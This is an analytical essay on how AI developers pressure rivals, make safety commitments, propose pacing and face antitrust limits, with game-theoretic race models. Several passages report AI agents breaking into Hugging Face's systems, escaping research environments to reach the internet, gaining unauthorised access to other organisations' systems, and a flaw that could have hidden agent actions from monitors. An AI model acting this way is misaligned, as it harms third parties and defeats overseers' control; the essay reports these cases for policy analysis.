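A company that thinks a rival's system is unsafe can publish evidence, refuse to supply the rival, ask a government to step in, sue, or offer to hold back if the rival does the same. The company usually gains customers if the rival slows down, so others have to judge how much of the complaint is about safety.

### What a company can do about a rival

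In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that AI companies give competitors early access to new models to look for security risks (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Competitors are among the few able to find subtle faults in such models, but they would also learn what a rival was about to sell, and they could delay its release by exaggerating a fault. Their findings would be more persuasive, and exaggeration harder, if they had to hand their tests to a government institute that had no stake in the result and could repeat them. The rival's secrets would still be exposed.

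American developers already refuse access to accounts they suspect of distillation. Suppliers have a similar power. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Musk could therefore, in principle, slow a competitor by withdrawing computing power. But he would lose the revenue, and few people would believe he had done it only for safety.

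Companies also compete for researchers, who may choose an employer partly for its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This could raise standards at other companies without a public accusation, although the evidence is one chief executive's account.

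Staff can also pressure their own employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

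Lobbying can achieve the most, because a law also binds companies that would never cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes that leading developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. In September, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. OpenAI made similar requests in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and endorsed four California bills.

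Both companies would have to obey the rules they propose, which is a point in their favour. But a rule that binds everyone can hurt small competitors more. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. OpenAI proposes to apply the requirements only to a handful of well-resourced developers, which would avoid this problem as long as legislators set the threshold high enough.

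A company that sues a rival must usually show that it has suffered a legal injury itself. It can sue over stolen trade secrets or a broken contract, but rarely over the possibility that a rival's model will endanger the public. Hugging Face did suffer an injury when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and it chose to investigate jointly with OpenAI.

### What companies have promised to do about rivals

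A company can also state in advance how it will respond to a rival's behaviour. The most generous such commitment is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", a lower threshold than the 75% in Belfield's version of the deployment problem.

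A rival that trusted OpenAI's promise to help a sufficiently safe competitor would have less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safe enough, and if it decided yes, it would have to give up an enormous business.

OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leaves out the promise to step aside. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company's position is unclear, but a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

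Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical capability could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is relaxing them, and keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

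OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic had gone further than either OpenAI document by promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Anthropic argues that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

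In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise includes no measurable threshold for stopping and gives outsiders no say in when to stop. OpenAI has made a similar promise to slow or stop systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Each company judges the danger itself, although it would lose revenue by keeping its promise.

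### How a conditional promise can deter a rival or lower standards

A clause like the one in OpenAI's framework can discourage a rival from dropping safeguards. Suppose a rival would gain 30 by dropping an expensive safeguard while OpenAI keeps its own, because the rival's product becomes cheaper and refuses fewer requests. Dropping the safeguard also brings expected losses of 10 from accidents and lawsuits, so the rival's net gain is 20. If OpenAI would respond by relaxing its own safeguard, the rival's gain might fall to 5. After the same expected losses, the rival would be 5 worse off, so it should keep the safeguard.

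The conditions that protect the public weaken this effect, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival and so can't remove all of the rival's advantage. If the rival still gained 15 after OpenAI had responded, dropping the safeguard would leave it 5 ahead, and the clause would not deter it. Nor will the clause deter a developer that gives its model away for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's sales.

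If the clause fails to deter a rival from deploying an unsafe system, it can spread the rival's lower standard to other companies. Suppose several companies adopt the same clause, each promising only to stay safer than the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards stop 60% of attempts at misuse, the others could drop from stopping 99% to 65% and still keep that part of the promise.

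Companies would also have to show that they were not meaningfully increasing the overall risk. This condition is stronger, but each company applies it only to its own decision. If ten successive adjustments each raise the risk by 2%, every company might call its own contribution negligible, while the total risk rises by about 22%. A joint limit on the total would prevent this, but no company can impose one through its own framework.

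A rival's conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't formally adjust its requirements. Under the company's framework, its internal safety group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This is sensible if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, since refusing them would achieve less. But OpenAI promises a public announcement only when it formally lowers its requirements, so outsiders might not notice if the group became more lenient.

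### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first large test of restraint followed its own failure. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from how its attempts are scored. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have Critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did have these abilities.

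In 2025 OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document when it found that Astra might already have reached that level.

The new precautions were a substantial burden. OpenAI began monitoring far more of what its models did with tools, and told its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert as false within 30 minutes. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would have to do about 17% less of that work. Some of these precautions would have been necessary anyway, because OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents and had to repair its systems. OpenAI also held back its largest run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, which is a better sign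 that it was willing to go slower for safety.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Yet in its own evaluations, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models reached the live internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Those incidents were less severe than OpenAI's, and better safeguards might have been enough. But OpenAI took the more drastic precaution in August, despite Anthropic's reputation as the more careful company.

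A rival could also have used the pause to catch up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI, which had paused, with Meta, which was speeding up.

### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

A month later, Anthropic was arguing for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

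Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system would behave. Now that researchers could learn more, he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

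The plan has three steps. In the first, each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they can report incidents and check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

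Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) usefully distinguishes the embedded evaluators, which require Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, from the other two steps, which would also bind its competitors. On this view, only the embedded evaluators are a costly signal of Anthropic's own intentions.

The evaluators may be less effective than Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that supervisors can influence a bank only because the government can impose serious penalties. Suppose skipping a safety test is worth 50 to a company, embedded evaluators would notice 90% of the time, and the bad publicity would cost it 20. Its expected loss is only 18, so it skips the test. A fine of 100 would raise the expected loss to 108, so it would run the test. Evaluators are still valuable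 without a fine, because they tell the public and rival companies what is happening, but the company may decide to tolerate their criticism.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, states that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also questions the independence of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, because of alleged links between a funder and Anthropic. A paid evaluator can do honest work, as auditors often do, but has a reason to avoid upsetting a client that pays it $200 million a year. A rule that let a regulator choose the evaluator, or stopped the company from dismissing it, would deal with much of this problem.

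### How rivals and critics replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had already called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but later qualified this. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but not the risk of agents escaping during internal tests.

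Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body. The body would test leading models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Neither his endorsement nor Musk's committed their companies to slow down unilaterally.

Critics thought the leading companies were trying to protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argued that the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself, and that a company so worried about AI might have delayed its share sale.

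A slowdown that limited each company's rate of progress would favour the leaders by preserving the gaps between companies. Alberto, a blogger who took Amodei's concern at face value, thought in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But these two leaders would have the most to lose from a common cap on capability, since followers could keep improving until they reached it.

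### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, including a plain agreement to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by several companies to slow down together could fall into the stricter category, and then even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each decided its own timetable.

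Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

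OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety, and said that OpenAI had been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several current and former antitrust officials held similar views. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet with any leading developer that has a concern.

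Lehane and Amodei were partly discussing different things, so Lehane can be right that safety talks are legal even if Amodei is right that an agreement on pace might not be. A 2014 government statement accepts that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning could cover a warning about how agents escape from a test environment. It doesn't clearly cover an agreement on how fast to improve models or when to release them. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes beyond the narrow waiver Amodei described.

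Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The claim may fail, since several people can support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. But if a company offers to restrain itself if its rivals do the same, a clearer and more public offer is more likely to be believed and also looks more like evidence of an illegal agreement. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

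### The White House Accord

Trump had rejected a slowdown, but on September 29 he announced a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

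Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of its four layers limits the pace of development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An independent evaluator could also do much less than one with permanent access to a company's training work.

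Still, the Accord brought in companies that had made no comparable offer on September 12. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed it and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop those standards, which lawmakers could later write into law. If a company ignored the Accord, the others could at least point to its public commitment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

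OpenAI was already in its second pause when the Accord was signed. On September 2, one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet.

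OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It fixed the flaws and barred internet access during its most advanced training. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a review of OpenAI's earlier systems earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

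Both pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without waiting for its competitors. They were short, and OpenAI ended them when it was satisfied with its own repairs. Pacing in Amodei's sense would require a company to keep waiting after fixing known faults if researchers still didn't understand the next model well enough.

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed principles for a US law. These included risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

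Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards more effectively when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The campaign's central charge, reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within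 a week.

The charge of inconsistency has some merit. A company that believes self-improving AI could escape human control takes a serious risk by helping to bring it closer, even if it expects to be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's defence is that others would build the technology anyway. That defence is stronger if Anthropic raises its rivals' standards than if its success mainly makes them hurry.

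Other companies would also struggle with this test. OpenAI also warns about self-improving AI while building systems that speed up AI research, and its latest principles omit the promise to step aside for a safer rival. It lost control of its agents in the most serious known incident, then paused twice. Anthropic gave up its commitments to pause, but it promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. Musk and Hassabis supported pacing but did not promise on September 12 to slow their own companies, and Meta committed only to voluntary controls when it signed the Accord. It makes sense to single out Anthropic to hold it to its own claims, but doing so doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors.

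A campaign aimed at one company could also lead others to promise less, if the company that talks most about danger attracts the most criticism for inconsistency. Critics can reduce this risk by publishing the same information about every developer, such as what it has promised, who can check whether it keeps its promises, and what it has given up to keep them.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

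Insisting on limits has also hurt Anthropic. It sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating the company as a possible danger to the military systems that use its products.

In August a federal court in California found that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

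That reasoning has a practical basis, since a military that relies on a model during an operation needs to know that the supplier won't change it or make it refuse an order. But the reasoning applies to much more than Anthropic's two conditions, because any developer that keeps control of a model can influence how it behaves. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by controlling its own copy or requiring notice of changes, but neither would settle whether it should use the model for surveillance.

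In the terms used for coercion between states, the California court saw the government's action as punishment for what Anthropic had said, while the appeals court accepted it as a precaution against what Anthropic might do. Either way, other developers may conclude that insisting on limits can be expensive. Suppose a government contract is worth 50 to a company, and insisting on a limit gives it a 60% chance of losing the contract. Its expected loss is 30, before counting any wider damage from being called a security risk. If a competitor will accept the work without the limit, the company may lose the contract and still fail to prevent the use it objected to.

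The ruling also complicates the proposal that American AI systems should refuse to help dominate other countries, even when the U.S. government asks. A company that builds in such a refusal is using the kind of influence over its model that the court accepted as a security risk. Congress could remove the conflict by writing the limit into law, because the company would then be following a public rule instead of imposing its own. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

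## How racing changes the incentives

If a company turns down a military contract on principle, a less scrupulous competitor may take it. Any safety measure that slows a developer down similarly risks letting a less careful rival get ahead. Developers therefore decide how careful to be partly based on how careful they expect their rivals to be, and pressure on one developer affects the others.

### Two simple games

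Suppose two developers each choose between caution, which takes longer, and haste. The table gives a developer's payoff in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | Both cautious | Cautious against hasty | Hasty against cautious | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer always does better by hurrying. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival hurries. Both developers therefore hurry and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by being careful. Promises to be careful don't help, because each developer would still gain by breaking its own. But if hurrying carries a penalty larger than 1, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

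Like any threat, sanctions deter haste only to the extent that the expected penalty for haste exceeds the one for caution. Suppose sanctions would impose a loss of 3 on a developer, and it faces a 40% chance of them if it hurries and a 10% chance if it takes care. Hurrying then raises its expected loss by 0.9, which is not quite enough to deter it.

In the trust dilemma, a developer does best if both are careful, but it prefers to hurry if its rival does. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival will be careful, caution is worth 1.6 on average and haste 1.8, so it hurries. At 60%, caution is worth 2.4 and haste 2.2, so it is careful. Believable information that raises its confidence from 40% to 60% can therefore lead it to choose caution, as a penalty would. A rumour of a secret project could just as easily lower that confidence and lead it to hurry.

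### Which game describes the AI race?

The argument for seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that the winner keeps most of the gains from haste, while everyone shares the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how critics used this argument against a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

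Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a problem of trust, because a state that understood the dangers of superintelligence would prefer that nobody built it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its maker's, and it would probably have to improve too fast for methods of control to keep up. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, which would undermine the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

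In their illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. This low threshold depends on racing alone being worth much less than mutual restraint. A government that is confident of controlling the system and surviving its rival's reaction may value racing alone more than mutual restraint, which would return it to a prisoner's dilemma.

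Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a state that would race. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as disastrous as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10%, the United States would decide not to build it.

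Developers' public statements don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In September, several chief executives welcomed the idea of pacing AI development, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, because it would also want its rivals to slow down. OpenAI's two short pauses are better evidence that it is willing to be careful.

The same developers may also face a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts (another name for trust dilemmas). Two companies might each want the most capable model and still both prefer a common standard for containing agents, because one company's accident could make the public angry at both.

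### Does a greater danger make states more careful?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a race that begins as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, assuming that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.

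The result also depends on the rival, as a simplified example with the same 15% shows. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and a disaster harms each state by D. Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a cautious one wins 90% of the time. Only a winner that raced can cause a disaster.

If the rival is cautious, a state's payoff is 0.5 from caution and 0.765 − 0.135D from racing, where D is the harm from a disaster, so racing is better only if D is below about 2. If the rival races, the payoff is 0.1 − 0.135D from caution and 0.425 − 0.15D from racing, so caution is better only if D is above about 22. Between those values, the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each does better by matching what the other does. A state facing a racing rival has little reason to hold back, because joining the race raises the chance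 of disaster only from 13.5% to 15%.

Tan considers an extreme case in which a race is already under way and the loser gets almost nothing. A disaster harms a developer equally whether it or its rival caused it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect when the developer deploys. Developers then deploy even when their expected payoff is negative, and Tan finds that a worse potential disaster only widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race.

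Tan's result assumes that a developer can't make a disaster less likely by waiting. If waiting gives a rival more time to be careful, the size of the disaster matters again. OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in even though Meta was speeding up, which counts somewhat against the prediction about smaller disasters.

Tan's model comes closest of these to including sanctions. Tan proposes a penalty that only the developer responsible for an unsafe deployment would pay. In a two-player race, the penalty must equal the combined harm to both players, so if a disaster would harm each of them by 500, the penalty has to be 1,000. Because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, a government would have to impose it earlier, for deploying a system without certification.

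Tan also suggests sharing the prize. If the winner of a prize worth 100 had to give the loser 40, the difference between winning and losing would shrink from 100 to 20. But the winner might use its new power to break a promise to share, and the same commitment problem makes reassurance difficult.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

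Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning rather than losing to a safe rival is worth the safety level, s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Both teams therefore gain by cutting safety until s falls to 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%.

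With n teams, this reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting gains less. At μ = 2, the two enemies in the example choose complete safety. The formulas for the three levels of information give these chances of disaster at μ = 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
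|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk and usually reduces it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

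Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities can increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the size of the lead limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy. If it chose a safety level above 0.2, the enemy would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe.

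In the trust dilemma, by contrast, information helped because developers learned whether a rival was being careful rather than, as here, how much progress it had made. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is following its safety rules may slow a race, but they may speed it up if they also reveal that the rival is only a month behind.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, races are safer when capabilities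 are public than when each state knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive.

Small leads haven't been decisive in AI so far. When Kimi K3 caught up with the best public American models, the American companies lost some of their advantage but could keep competing. Automated AI research could change this if it turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but no team had to win the race before agents broke into Hugging Face. If losing teams can also cause disasters, the model understates the risk. The model also has every team choose its level of safety only once, so teams can't learn from an accident or respond to outside pressure.

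### When a laggard takes more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between two states that gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close will cut corners on safety, because it has a real chance of winning and finds losing unacceptable. In that case, the risk to both falls if the laggard catches up.

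These results complicate the case for holding a rival back. Chip controls might make a hostile rival less dangerous if they leave it too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if they leave it only slightly behind. They could also make it more hostile. Nobody can say with confidence how far behind China is, and the gap may differ between public and unreleased models.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern, which they call "subversion". If the leader expects to win and fears a catastrophe, it pauses, and the laggard uses the pause to race. Pressuring the leader would achieve little here, because the leader is already careful.

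Better safety technology can also increase the danger, according to Stafford and colleagues. A state might refuse to deploy a system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster but accept a 20% chance. A discovery that lowers the risk to 20% would then lead the state to deploy the system, raising the actual chance of disaster from zero to 20%. Further improvements would lower that chance again.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain that gives the laggard a reason not to gamble. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a similar bargain, in which most members renounce nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is within a certain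 range.

### What lost position adds to the cost of complying

A race also makes a rival harder to coerce. In the earlier example, refusing made sanctions of 100 more likely by 40 percentage points, which added an expected loss of 40. The developer would lose only 30 by complying, so it complied. If complying also lets competitors overtake it, and it loses another 25 as a result, C (the loss from complying) rises from 30 to 55 and the same threat fails.

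The coercer could raise the sanctions above 137.5, but it might do better to reduce the developer's loss of position. Complying would not put the developer behind if its competitors accepted the same limit. If it thought the chance of this was above 60%, its expected loss of position would be below 10 and it would yield. A demand on every developer at once can therefore succeed even when a demand on only one would fail.

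The US government could have used this approach with Kimi K3. If Moonshot alone had kept its weights private, it would have been at a disadvantage to other Chinese developers. A common testing requirement would have removed much of that disadvantage, at least within China. The United States would have had to accept limits of its own to remove Moonshot's disadvantage against American companies too, and Trump ruled that out in September.

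Racing can also strengthen a threat, because sanctions, like compliance, may put a developer behind. If losing its chips would set the developer back another 50 in the race, H rises to 150 and the threat is worth 60, which is more than 55, so the developer yields again. The effect of a race on coercion therefore depends on whether complying or being punished would set the target back more.

### How pressure can speed up or slow down a race

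A developer that expects punishment for a dangerous project has a reason to hide it. Rivals then become less confident that it is being careful. In a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to be cautious only if it expects the other to be, this can lead them to rush. Secrecy is also risky for a leading state. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals will keep pace if their spies can steal its research, but may see an attack as their only option if the spies can't.

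Pressure also encourages self-reliance, which makes later threats less effective. China was already investing heavily in its own chip industry when the United States tightened export controls in 2022, and Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Suppose access to American computing is worth 50 to a Chinese developer today. If Chinese chips could replace 60% of it in a few years, the developer would then lose only 20 if the United States cut off access.

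The timing of a rule can also make developers rush. If a government announces in October that it will punish releases from January, developers have a reason to release in December, before they have finished testing. China avoided a similar problem with its proposed export limits by requiring registration immediately.

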